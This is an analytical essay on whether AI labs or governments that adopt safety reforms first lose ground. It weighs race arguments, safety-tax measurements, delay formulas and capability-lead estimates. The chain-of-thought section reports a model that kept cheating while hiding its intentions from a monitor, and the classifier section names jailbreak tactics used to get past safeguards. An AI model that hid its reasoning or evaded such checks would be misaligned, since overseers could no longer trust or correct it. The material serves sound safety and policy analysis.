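# Does Reforming AI Development Put the First to Reform at a Competitive Disadvantage?

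## The claim that whoever reforms first falls behind

A small number of companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Their models write software, carry out research and operate computers with little supervision, and many of the people who build them think the technology is dangerous as well as useful. Someone might use a model to break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, or a model might act against its developer's wishes. To reduce such risks, a lab can change how it develops or releases AI, and a government can require the labs under its authority to do so. Here, "reform" means any such change, from slower research to fuller disclosure, and the "first reformer" is the company or government that makes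 one before its rivals do.

The most common argument against reforming is that rivals might not. A lab that spends three extra months on testing may lose customers and investors to a lab that does not, and another lab's model may still cause the harm it was worried about. Governments make the same argument about other countries. The argument is serious but imprecise, because people use it against reforms that would delay a lab by years as well as reforms that would require some paperwork.

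### Who makes the claim

In July 2026, employees of the frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the world may need a way to gain time, but that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". So they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier. The signatories claim only that this pressure exists, and a lab that slowed down despite it could still lose very little.

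The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, comes closer to predicting a loss. It says firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages", and a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious ones. Countries may face a similar trade-off, particularly when they think others are not adopting comparable measures. The passage does not estimate the size of either loss.

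Politicians tend to state the claim more bluntly. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium on AI development in September 2026 "because then we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). But he did not apply the claim to every reform. In the same remarks he called for independent auditors and for transparency from developers, and said that companies that want to slow down should do so.

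*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) presents the claim in its strongest form. It argues that a developer that accelerates may capture the whole market if competitors hold back, while one that holds back becomes obsolete if competitors accelerate. On this reasoning, accelerating is the better choice in both cases, and reforming first is a mistake.

### The view that there is no race to lose

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson reject most of this. They point out that competition in AI, unlike a race, has no finish line. A country that pulls ahead gains a temporary advantage, as countries with new weapons usually have. To make it permanent, the country would have to conquer its rival, cripple it or threaten it with annihilation, which is not what most people mean by winning.

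Arbel and Tokson also argue that AI knowledge spreads to competitors. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, and said little about its methods. DeepSeek had its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that o1 showed the approach worked, so competitors could then focus their effort on it. Competitors can also copy more directly. Anthropic has documented three Chinese companies using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to collect its models' answers and train their own models on them. Arbel and Tokson also see few network effects in the AI market, meaning that a product gains little usefulness from having more users, so an early leader has little to keep its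 customers from switching.

If knowledge leaks this freely, a leader that slows down also slows its imitators to some extent, and a lab that drops back can copy its way forward again. Both points favour the first reformer, but it is unclear how far to trust them. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades because they rest on factories and know-how that are hard to copy, and frontier AI depends heavily on chips. They also consider whether recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, might turn a short lead into a lasting one, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent that. They were writing in May 2026, and by September Amodei (2026) was reporting in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer,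 mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. A laggard may still catch up once its own systems enter the same cycle, as Arbel and Tokson predict, but a gap of a few months probably matters more now than it did when they wrote. Their argument is also mostly about countries, whereas a company can lose a year's revenue whether or not anyone can win the race permanently.

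### Four premises

The two camps are often arguing about different facts. For a reform to put the first reformer at a serious disadvantage, four things have to be true:

1. The reform slows the reformer.
2. The delay is large next to the reformer's lead, which is the time a rival would need to match what the reformer can do today.
3. Rivals do not slow down in turn.
4. The lost position is costly and hard to regain.

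Whether each of these is true depends on the reform. Some reforms use up money or computing power, or reduce model performance, instead of taking time. The field's term for the total burden is a "safety tax". A lab short of money or computing power also ends up slower, so the list covers these reforms too.

Whether a lab that slows down first falls behind depends on how long the delay is compared with its lead. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is "nowhere near that long". He concludes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that an international agreement is probably necessary. The delays Anthropic announced in November 2026 are much shorter. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and will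 delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"*). A lead of several months would cover these delays but not the slowdown Lifland describes. The reforms a lab can make without falling behind may therefore not be the ones that make much difference. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the 14 days as hopelessly inadequate.

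Whether rivals slow down depends partly on what the reformer does. Players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) based their choices on their opponent's earlier moves, and they leaned more towards the unsafe option when they were behind. A first reformer can also limit its loss by setting terms. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which the lab resumes training if nobody follows. Among states, the early signs are discouraging. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, answered the American calls for a slowdown by telling a Hong Kong forum in December 2026 that "development is paramount", according to Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. Gao is an adviser and was not announcing government policy.

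Arbel and Tokson direct most of their criticism at claims about how much a lab loses by giving up its position, and here being first to reach a capability gets confused with being first to reform. A first-mover advantage is the lasting gain from reaching a capability or a market before others. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats it as a number from 0, where winning brings no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Whatever its size, this advantage works against the first reformer only if the reform makes it arrive later. A lab can be early both in reaching a capability and in holding it back. Anthropic was in roughly this position in April 2026, when it revealed that Claude Mythos, an unreleased model, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows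 for safety slowdown* recounts.

### Which reforms have to cost speed

Reforms fall into about six kinds, and only one of them slows research by definition.

| Reform | Example | Must it slow research? |
|---|---|---|
| Slower research | Starting to train the next model some weeks late | Yes, that is its purpose |
| Longer testing | Two more months of evaluation before release | No, if work on the next model goes on meanwhile |
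| Added safeguards | Vetting users, monitoring how they use the model | No, but they take staff and computing power |
| Withheld release | Keeping a finished model inside the company | No, but it gives up revenue |
| Abandoned training method | Dropping a technique that makes models harder to oversee | Only if the substitute is worse |
| Disclosure | Publishing risk reports, admitting outside evaluators | No, but it takes staff time and can inform rivals |

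The "no" answers hold only for a limited time and under some conditions. Revenue pays for computing power, so a lab that keeps its best model off the market for a year will probably have less to spend on the next one. Testing does slow research if the lab may not use the model internally until the testers have finished. Still, a withheld model is useful to its owner. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) uses a theoretical model that separates what a firm can do internally from what it has deployed. It finds that a longer lag between the two lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes cheating on an agreement to slow down more tempting. The lag also means that a lab with nothing new on sale has not necessarily fallen behind.

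Several of these reforms are already common practice. Bengio and colleagues list staged releases, user vetting and transparency reports among the measures companies use, and count 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. They caution that there is limited evidence on how well such measures work, but their count is hard to reconcile with the idea that any reform ruins the company that adopts it. Amodei also distinguishes between reforms. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, but he thinks limits on the rate of progress require coordination across the industry and then between governments.

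### Companies and states

Companies compete for customers, capital and staff, and a government can change the terms of that race by imposing the same rule on all of them. States compete for economic and military power, and no higher authority can impose such a rule on them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes this point about races to the bottom, which regulation can sometimes control within a state but hardly beyond it.

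People often object to a proposal about competition among American labs by citing competition with foreign ones. Suppose one American lab slows down and another takes the lead. The first lab has lost something, perhaps a great deal, but the United States has lost little or nothing. Anthropic has said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Downes 2026, a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Anyone who cites China as a reason against a single lab's reform therefore has to show that the reform would delay the best American model, whoever makes it. A rule for all American labs would remove the disadvantage among them but leave any disadvantage against foreign labs.

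Companies also answer to investors. Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, and that AI stocks fell in the week the two companies' leaders called for a slowdown. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares, which were on sale by November, rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its waiting period and delayed training. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that investors punish every act of restraint.

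### Some terms from game theory

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Driving on the left in Britain is an example, because a driver who switched to the right alone would risk a collision.

Two games matter most to the argument about reform. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. For example, if two shops would each profit from undercutting the other, both end up with low prices and thin profits. In a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint, and otherwise prefers to race. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, so a hunter who expects to be deserted goes after a hare. Changing a single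 payoff turns one game into the other. The numbers here are invented and show one lab's payoff, where higher is better.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab restrains itself | 3 | 0 |
| Lab races | 4 in a prisoner's dilemma, 2 in a stag hunt | 1 |

If a lab's payoff from racing against a restrained rival is 4, it does better by racing whatever its rival does, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to race. If that payoff is 2, mutual racing is still an equilibrium, but so is mutual restraint, and each lab's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

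Commentators usually describe the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios calls it a classic case, and Martin thinks the companies see it that way too, since neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. But wanting assurance fits the stag hunt better, because in a one-off prisoner's dilemma a lab would race even if it were certain its rival would hold back. LawAI, a legal research institute, compares the contest between the United States and China to a footrace that the runners can agree to cancel. It argues that when the two are nearly level, each must take the possibility of losing seriously, which makes running less attractive. Researchers use formal models of AI races to try to work out which game the real payoffs produce.

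Those payoffs depend partly on the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. A steady hazard rate of 1% a month gives a chance of about 11% over a year. If racing raises the rate enough, winning alone is worth less than holding back together, and the 4 in the table becomes a 2. Slowing down also lengthens the period of exposure, so it does not automatically lower the total risk. A lab that halves the monthly rate but takes twice as long to reach the same capability runs about the same risk overall.

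## Estimating how much a reform slows a developer

Four numbers measure the burden a reform places on the lab that adopts it: the calendar delay, the computing power used, the loss in model performance and the revenue forgone. Each needs a note of how often the lab incurs it. Retraining a model is a one-off expense, while screening every conversation is an ongoing expense for as long as the model is on sale.

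Only the first number measures delay directly, but the losses measured by the other three can also cause delay. A lab with less money or computing power does less research, and a weaker model helps researchers less in building its successor. The revenue loss is easy to overstate because the old model stays on sale while the new one is delayed. If the delay lasts a month, the lab loses the extra income the new model would have earned that month, plus later income from customers who leave in the meantime and do not come back.

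### What safety training does to reasoning

Researchers often use "safety tax" for only one part of the burden, the drop in a model's ordinary abilities after safety training. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the model's reasoning score before the training minus its score afterwards, or zero if the score does not fall. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to work on an "alignment tax" by Askell and colleagues in 2021. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early study in which training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

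The tax can be severe for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, going through the set five times. They tried two sets of refusals. SafeChain contained long chains of thought, while DirectRefusal contained a short fixed thought followed by a flat refusal. They then measured accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and counted how many of 1,000 new harmful questions drew a harmful answer.

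| Stage of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at mathematics and science than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered performance by about seven points and removed only half of the harmful answers. The training took between 10 and 15 minutes on eight graphics processors, so a lab that measured only time would have missed the loss in performance.

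The tax also depended on how well the training data matched the model. SafeChain lowered the science score of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by only one point. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the SafeChain examples came from a related DeepSeek model, so training on them changed the model's behavior less. But the share of harmful answers also fell less, from 50.7% to 42.1%.

This procedure was crude because it added safety training at the end, without mixing in ordinary problems to maintain the model's ability to solve them. Sun and colleagues train on both kinds of material at once and correct for conflicts between them. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters. When the adjustment that improves safety would make reasoning worse, their method subtracts the conflicting part and keeps the rest. This guarantees no loss of reasoning only to a first approximation,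 so small losses can still build up over many steps.

The losses in capability seem small. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average capability score, covering mathematics, coding and general knowledge, fell from 65.5 to 64.8, while the average safety score rose from 44 to 93. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the capability score rose slightly, from 73.4 to 73.8. For DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues report only a general-knowledge score, which fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

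However, safety training also made the 7-billion-parameter model refuse more harmless requests. When Sun and colleagues tested it on harmless requests that look harmful, the original model wrongly refused 4.7% of them and the safety-trained one refused 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3%. The general score of 64.8 seems to belong to the version that refused nearly half, since the model with that score has the same safety scores. The test requests are deliberately tricky, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, but a lab that checked only its reasoning scores would miss a problem that its customers would notice.

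Neither group tested a current frontier model, and a lab can work much harder to reduce the tax than either did. Their figures are better evidence of how much the method matters than of what a frontier lab would lose today.

### Running costs, and how fast they fall

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case of a safeguard with a running cost. These separate models screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mainly to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request so that a model ignores its safety training. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) acknowledges that the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. An improved version still added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model. The research paper of the same name, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025),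 found that the improved version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 real conversations.

The cost of running the classifiers rose at first, but within about a year it had mostly gone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could get past the classifiers by scattering a request through a long document or having the model answer in code words. The team replaced the separate checks on questions and answers with one classifier that reads both together. This more than halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but it cost 50% more to run. They then put a cheaper classifier in front, which passed only about a tenth of the traffic to the combined classifier. Together with newer models and other engineering, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. They also added probes, which are simple detectors that read signals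 the main model already produces. The finished system cost less than a fortieth as much to run as the combined classifier.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing power at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4, and the refusal rate on harmless requests at 0.05% over a month of real use with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 1% figure is consistent with increasing 23.7% by half, to about 36%, and then dividing by 40, which gives 0.9%. Testers also found fewer serious weaknesses, about 5 per million attempts in the final system compared with about 19 per million in the earlier kind.

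In early 2025 this safeguard took a quarter more computing power to run a model, and the redesigned version adds less than a twentieth of that. A forecast for several years should therefore allow for better versions of a safeguard than the one measured. Neither Anthropic nor Cunningham and colleagues say how many staff or how much computing power the redesign needed. Being first did put Anthropic at some disadvantage here, because it had to produce both the inefficient version and the redesign, while a rival can now start from the published method.

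### The price of readable reasoning

Some safety taxes may grow as models improve. Labs monitor a model for misbehaviour partly by having another model read its chain of thought, which works only while the chain of thought reflects what the model is doing. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, reports that rewarding a model a little for having thoughts that a monitor approved of made it more capable and better behaved, but that with too much of this training it kept cheating and hid its intentions. The paper concludes that labs may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by giving up that kind of training.

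OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures what a lab gives up by choosing a model that is easier to monitor. Its researchers trained a family of models, varying the computing power used in initial training by a factor of 100, and gave them all the same further training. They ran each model with short and long reasoning and compared how well a monitor could predict its behaviour from that reasoning. A small model that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly and could be nearly as capable, but it used more computing power for each answer. OpenAI gives no single percentage for this tradeoff because it varies with the models compared. The researchers trained each model only once and did not count the extra time that users would wait.

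In the same study, long runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) did little harm to readability. But OpenAI's documentation for its newer model GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Astra uses a more efficient design in which part of the reasoning never appears in ordinary language. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's researchers said they had limited their use of this design to keep the reasoning legible.

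Limiting designs to those with readable reasoning is a real safety tax, and OpenAI says preserving readable reasoning is still a core goal of its research. The tax is the efficiency OpenAI gave up, which only an internal comparison of readable and unreadable designs could show. If unreadable designs keep improving, the same limit will sacrifice more efficiency each year, whereas the classifiers' overhead fell.

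### When testing time is a delay

The delay from outside testing looks like the simplest to estimate, because it is measured in days. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects the testing periods that labs and testers disclose. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had seven days with an early version of GPT-4.5, according to OpenAI's report on the model. METR reports that its work on GPT-5 took three weeks, and it received a first version four weeks before release. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, the UK AI Security Institute had three working days with the model. Apollo Research, another evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take much longer.

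The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. A lab that now allows one week would add about three weeks to its release date if all other work stopped during testing. Engineers can usually keep preparing the product while testers work on an early version, so the delay is usually shorter. Its length depends on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before. The three extra weeks of testing would delay the next model by three weeks only if work on that model could not proceed without the results.

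A lab can also shorten the testing without weakening it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model and soon reach its usage limit. Giving them more access would let them run more tests in the same week, so the lab would use more computing power rather than more time.

Some evaluators want to test models during training, and Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that a dangerous model could do harm inside the lab before its release. Testing saved copies of a model while training continues causes almost no delay, but if training has to stop until testers approve each copy, every day of testing adds a day of delay.

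The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's 14-day wait before it puts a new model to work on the next one. Its researchers can use the older model in the meantime, so they lose only the extra help the new one would have given. But the wait recurs with every frontier model, and they will lose more if each model helps with research much more than the last. Even when a security incident forces a lab to halt work, the halt need not cover everything. After one such incident, OpenAI restarted some of its research under new controls while other work waited for further changes.

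### Turning lost computing power into months

If a reform takes a tenth of a lab's research computing power, the lab will take less than a tenth longer, according to a formula the economist Gan (2026) derives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan uses the formula to study a contest between labs, but the formula itself concerns one lab.

The lab starts with an AI that can automate the engineering side of AI research and finishes with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Let F measure its progress, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The speed of progress is

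dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K(t))^ε

Here K(t) is the lab's total computing power after t months, and x is the share of it that goes to research. φ(F) is the productivity of research at each level of progress F, and it rises with F because better models help build their successors. The exponent ε measures how much extra computing power helps. Gan sets it at one half, so a lab has to quadruple its research computing power to double its speed.

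Total computing power grows exponentially as K(t) = K₀ × exp(gt), where K₀ is the starting amount and g is the growth rate. γ stands for ε × g, and we assume the lab's research share stays constant.

1. Divide both sides by φ(F), so that everything about progress is on the left and everything about time is on the right:

   dF/φ(F) = (x × K₀)^ε × exp(γt) dt

2. Add up both sides from the start to the arrival date, T(x). The left side becomes a fixed total, A, which is the amount of research the whole journey requires:

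   A = (x × K₀)^ε × (exp(γT(x)) − 1)/γ

3. A lab at full speed, with research share x₀ and arrival date T₀, has to cover the same total. Set the two expressions for A equal, cancel K₀ and γ, and rearrange:

   exp(γT(x)) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (exp(γT₀) − 1)

The productivity term φ(F) drops out of the formula because both labs pass through the same levels of progress and get the same help from AI at each level. Using the formula therefore does not require estimating how strongly AI speeds up AI research.

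In Gan's example, a lab at full speed puts 50% of its computing power into research and arrives after 18 months. Computing power doubles every six months. With ε at one half, research capacity therefore doubles every 12 months, and exp(γT₀) is 2^(18/12), or 2.828. If the lab halves its research share to 25%, x₀/x is 2, and its square root is 1.414. The right-hand side is then 1 + 1.414 × 1.828, or 3.586. Research capacity has to grow by that factor before the lab arrives, which takes 12 × log₂(3.586), or 22.1 months instead of 18.

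Halving the research effort delays arrival by 4.1 months, or 23%, while a proportional slowdown would delay it by 18 months. The delay is shorter partly because computing power has diminishing returns, so half as much still gives 71% of the speed. That alone would reduce the delay to 7.5 months, with arrival at 25.5 months. The delay shrinks further because the slower lab does more of its work later, when it has more chips. A much deeper cut in research effort, from 50% to 7.7%, delays arrival by 12 months.

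These inputs are assumptions chosen to illustrate a scenario. Gan takes the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and no lab has confirmed the value of ε. The result for a halving is still fairly robust to changes in these assumptions. Arrival would move to 23.4 months if computing power doubled only once a year, or if it still doubled every six months but ε were 1, meaning no diminishing returns.

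A temporary cut delays a lab much less than a lasting one. If the lab stopped research completely for the first month and then returned to full speed, by the same equation it would arrive after 18.4 months, a delay of about 11 days. The delay is short because the lab has the fewest chips in that first month. The same stop just before the end would delay it by nearly a month. Someone who treats a single pause as a permanent reduction in speed will therefore overestimate the delay, especially if the pause comes early.

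The formula can also estimate how long the classifiers would delay a lab. Gan's full-speed lab spends 45% of its computing power on customers and 5% on safety research. Suppose it adopts the 2025 classifiers, keeps serving the same customers, and takes all the extra computing power from research. The 23.7% overhead on the customers' share uses 10.7% of the lab's total computing power, so research falls from 50% to 39.3%. Arrival then takes 19.4 months instead of 18, a delay of about six weeks. The later version has an overhead of 1%, which reduces the delay to a day or two. Both are upper estimates for this lab, because it could charge customers for part of the cost.

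Gan's formula assumes that the lab's computing power grows at the same rate whatever the lab does, but a reform that costs a lot of revenue could slow that growth. Suppose the lab keeps its research share at 50%, but lower sales force it to buy chips more slowly, so its computing power doubles every seven months instead of six. Solving the same equation with the slower growth gives an arrival time of 19.0 months, a delay of a month, even though the reform took no time or computing power away from research.

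## Measuring the lead a developer can afford to spend

A developer that delays by six weeks falls behind a rival that was one month behind it, but stays ahead of one that was six months behind. The lead is harder to estimate than the delay because it requires forecasting how long the rival will take to catch up. Most analysts use past results instead, scoring the rival's best model on a set of tests and finding how long ago the leader first had a model that good.

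### Counting back from a score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. On December 3, 2026, the best of them was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index that combines several tests. A closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had reached that score 93 days earlier, so Kimi was about three months behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

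The measured lag depends on the date of the count. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model on November 4, and it grew by a day every day after that. Meanwhile, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the best closed score to 368. The 93 days are the time since the frontier passed 337, but a developer considering stopping needs to know how long Moonshot will take to reach 368. *How far behind is open-source AI?* draws the same distinction. In its data, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 and matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already scored 60.

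The time by which a rival trails the leader equals the time it would need to catch up only if it follows the leader's path at the leader's speed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR data on the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, and puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. Closed models doubled their task length in 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. Open models doubled theirs in 3.9 months. At that pace they would close the gap in 3.1 months if closed models stopped improving, provided they could keep up the pace without an advancing leader to follow.

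The measured lag depends even more on the choice of test. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports an average lag of four months on Epoch's general index for early 2026, but about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that the top open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

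Even within cybersecurity, a model's lag can depend on the task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks that require many steps in a row. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, but only a model from almost seven months earlier on the simulated attacks. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated attacks than short tasks. In 2025 it measured gaps of six to ten months, so open models seem to be catching up in cybersecurity.

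Public tests probably understate how far a follower lags, because developers can tune a model to questions they can see. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public and eight to ten months where they are private.

Estimates of the lead also depend on the scoring method. Raschka puts Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, 71 days behind the frontier, which would make it level with the best closed models of that May. The research firm SemiAnalysis scores each model relative to the best result of its era. On that scale, no open model matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, until DeepSeek V3 appeared that December.

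All these counts start from models that outsiders can test, and Raschka warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 without a general release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, says an open model with comparable abilities arrived about five months after the announcement. Anthropic's real lead was longer, because it had Mythos before announcing it. The counts can also overstate a lead, since Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models to themselves, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026).

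### The gaps between the leading closed labs

Leads among American labs are much shorter. The table shows each lab's best score on Epoch AI's general index as of late May 2026, with Moonshot for comparison. Epoch AI treats 8 points as about four months, so the last column shows one month for every two points.

| Lab | Model | Score | Confidence interval | Months behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
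| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 | 1.6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 | 2.1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 | 3.9 |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the American labs is uncertain. The order on these scores also changed quickly, with Google overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic on February 19 and OpenAI retaking the lead on March 5.

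By November the two leaders were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found them roughly level on Epoch AI's index. But when Epoch's staff graded the models by hand on tasks from their own jobs, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. Customers might notice a difference like that even though it barely shows up on the index.

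A lab acting alone should therefore assume that its lead over the nearest American rival is two months at most, and possibly nothing.

### Why a halted leader is harder to catch

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months. But in *How to pace the US frontier*, it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because a halt would also slow Chinese labs, which get much of their speed from American ones, through algorithms that American researchers discovered and through distillation (training on another model's answers).

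Suppose a Chinese lab is six months behind. Over the next six months, it could normally learn from several new American models, some better than the one it is trying to match. After a halt, it can learn only from existing models. A model trained on another model's answers often ends up somewhat weaker than the original, so the lab has to find the remaining improvements itself. If that takes a year, the lab has taken twice as long as American labs did to make the same progress.

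The year is a forecaster's judgement, and no leading country has yet halted. Anthropic also thinks copying matters a great deal. It thinks Chinese labs are close behind because of distillation and loopholes in chip export controls, and that dealing with both could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. But Anthropic competes with these labs and is arguing for tighter controls, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

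A lab that stops alone gets much less of this protection, because its rivals can still learn from the other American labs. Theft could remove the protection altogether. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from being able to keep a determined state out of their systems, and a rival that steals the leader's best model catches up at once. The project therefore thinks that slowing down while improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead once AI surpasses human abilities.

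A halt is also reversible, and the AI Futures Project expects the United States to speed up again if China is about to take the lead. But someone would have to notice in time, which is difficult when estimates of the lead differ by several months.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, bases a rule for regulators on the catch-up year. A slowdown may not make any step in AI progress arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. Gan applies the limit to every step because a rival could overtake the leader at any point. A leader that falls 15 months behind the full-speed schedule therefore breaks the rule, even if it later makes up the time.

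### Nine to one in computing power

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written by Parrack for the research organisation Forethought, measures the United States' lead over China in computing power rather than months of research. Parrack argues that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, which amounts to a lead of several years. In Parrack's view, a research lead of a few months matters less because a rival can steal or copy the research. Parrack concludes that the United States can slow its research without losing its lead, as long as it keeps its chips and continues to use AI widely.

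The first step is to convert computing power into research speed. A leading American lab has only about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that the American lab would do research about 1.9 times as fast as the Chinese one if both had equally capable models. This ratio is close to the square root of 3.5, so the conversion implies nearly the same diminishing returns as the delay formula in the previous section.

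On these figures, the American lab could match the Chinese lab's research speed with about 29% of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. If it instead put twice as much computing power into research as its rival, its research would go about 1.4 times as fast and its lead would still grow.

The second step concerns the use of finished models. If the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies in offices, laboratories or the armed forces. The ratio would rise if China concentrated on research. If China has 1 unit of computing power, the United States has 9, and China uses half its unit for research, an American lab that matches this effort uses 0.5. That leaves the United States 8.5 for everything else, 17 times the 0.5 that China has left. Parrack also gives 17, but that figure includes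 the research of only one American lab. If three American labs each matched the Chinese effort, the ratio would be 15.

Parrack adds that slowing down might delay a developer less than it seems to, because haste causes accidents. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

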